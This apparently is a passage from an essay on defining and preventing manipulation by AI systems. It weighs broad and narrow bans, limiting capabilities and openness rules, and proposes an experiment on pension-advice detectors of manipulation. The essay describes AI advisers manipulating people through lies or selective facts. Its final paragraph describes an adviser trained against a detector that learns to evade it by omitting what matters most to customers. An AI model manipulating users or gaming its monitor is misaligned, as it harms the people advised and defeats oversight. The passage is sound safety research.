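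Armstrong expects bans to help most with systems of limited ability, which may not find methods the bans don't cover. He would also give AI systems values close to people's own, because a system that shares their values has less reason to manipulate them. With a capable system, this second measure would have to provide most of the protection, and it requires knowledge of human values that a ban on extremes doesn't.

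### Where silence is affordable

The choice between a broad ban and a narrow one depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Take all the conversations that might or might not be manipulative. Let p be the share that are, M the average damage done by one of those, and B the average benefit of one of the others. Forbidding all of them is better than allowing all of them if:

p × M > (1 − p) × B

If one in ten of the persuasive conversations a ban would block is manipulative, the ban is worthwhile only if a manipulative conversation does more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. The designer therefore still has to weigh harm against benefit to decide how broad a prohibition should be. But a rough estimate is often enough, because for some systems a ban would block almost no good persuasion.

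A system that sells train tickets or checks computer code doesn't have to change anyone's values to do its job, so B is close to zero and a strict rule sacrifices little. Harms would start from such tasks when training an AI to avoid manipulation. People would try to list every form manipulation could take within a small, familiar set of tasks, train the system to be passive outside that set, and then gradually widen it. A commenter under Byrnes's post goes further, arguing that the dilemma arises only when people hand part of their decision-making to an AI. A system that designs better machinery increases what people can do without taking a view on how they should use it, although it can still steer them by limiting what the machinery does.

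A designer could also limit a system's abilities instead of prohibiting actions. Byrnes imagines an AI that is a brilliant engineer but too socially clueless to manipulate anyone, even if it wanted to. The designer would have to withhold the skills that manipulation depends on, but would not have to define manipulation. Byrnes has some ideas for building such a system but doubts that it would stay clueless, because a sufficiently competent one would eventually learn to understand people.

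A strict ban on changing people's values is harder to justify when a service is meant to change minds. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. His initial values are as poor a standard as Bob's were after he came to believe in conspiracy theories, and a ban on changing them would rule out the therapy. It would also stop a doctor from making a patient care more about her health, and might stop an adviser from mentioning Ana's daughter.

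One commenter on Byrnes's post thinks manipulation becomes therapy or coaching if Charlie consents to it. Another replied that a fair number of people who consent to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated by it. When Charlie consents, he is predicting that he will welcome the changes, and he may be wrong.

Other commenters propose narrower prohibitions. Under one, an AI could try to make people fully understand the evidence it has found, but not try to influence what they conclude from it. If it found signs that another system was dangerous, it would make sure the auditors understood the argument, but it would not try to get around their prejudices if they then dismissed it. Under another, an AI could try to lead people to a particular conclusion, but only openly. If it disliked one of the company guidelines it was helping to write, it would attach a note explaining why instead of wording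 its summary so that the staff chose another. Ana's adviser would tell her that he had mentioned her daughter because he thought she might prefer to live nearby.

These rules seem the best compromise for a system designed to advise, since they allow the frank explanation and forbid the selective argument. But applying them still requires information about Ana, because they bring back Armstrong's problem of measuring understanding.

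### A test with and without people's interests

An experiment could measure how much a detector of manipulation gains from knowing what people care about, which a count of bits can't show. Researchers would recruit several thousand people who face a decision such as choosing a pension, and ask each person what matters to them before anyone advises them. They would then assign the participants at random to advisers. Some advisers would have instructions to inform, and others to steer the person towards a particular pension, by lying or by selecting facts. Before the decision became final, an independent adviser would tell everyone what the first one left out or got wrong. This would protect the participants and show who changes their mind once they know more.

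The researchers would train two detectors on the transcripts, using the same model and the same facts about pensions. Only one detector would also receive the participants' answers about what matters to them. Each training label would record only the adviser's instructions, to keep out judgments about interests. The researchers would then set both detectors to wrongly flag 5% of honest conversations, and compare how many of the steered conversations each caught.

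A value-light definition would be good enough for this kind of advice if the detector without the answers caught 88% and the one with them caught 90%, but not if the figures were 50% and 90%. The lies and the selective accounts need separate figures, because Ana's case suggests the gap will be small for lies and large for selective accounts.

To compare avoiding harm with pursuing benefit, the researchers could have a third system predict which pension each person would choose after hearing everything, and vary how many of each person's answers the systems received. If the detector stopped improving after two answers but the predictor kept improving up to twenty, recognising manipulation would take much less knowledge of people's interests than pursuing their benefit. If both kept improving at a similar rate, the hope that manipulation can be defined with little knowledge of people's values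 would be wrong for pensions and doubtful elsewhere.

A language model contains much information about what people usually want, so even the detector without answers would have some information about values. A model can predict that a retired couple wants a steady income, but not that one man wants to spend everything on restoring a boat before he is seventy. The experiment should therefore include enough people with unusual priorities to measure the gap for them separately.

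The last step would be to train an adviser against each detector, rewarding it for sales that the detector doesn't flag. An adviser trained against the detector that has no information about people's interests could learn to leave out what matters most to each customer, because that detector can't distinguish that omission from a harmless one. A gap between the detectors that stayed small after this training would be good evidence for a value-light definition. If the gap grew, the definition might still work for ordinary advisers, but not for systems that have learned to evade it.
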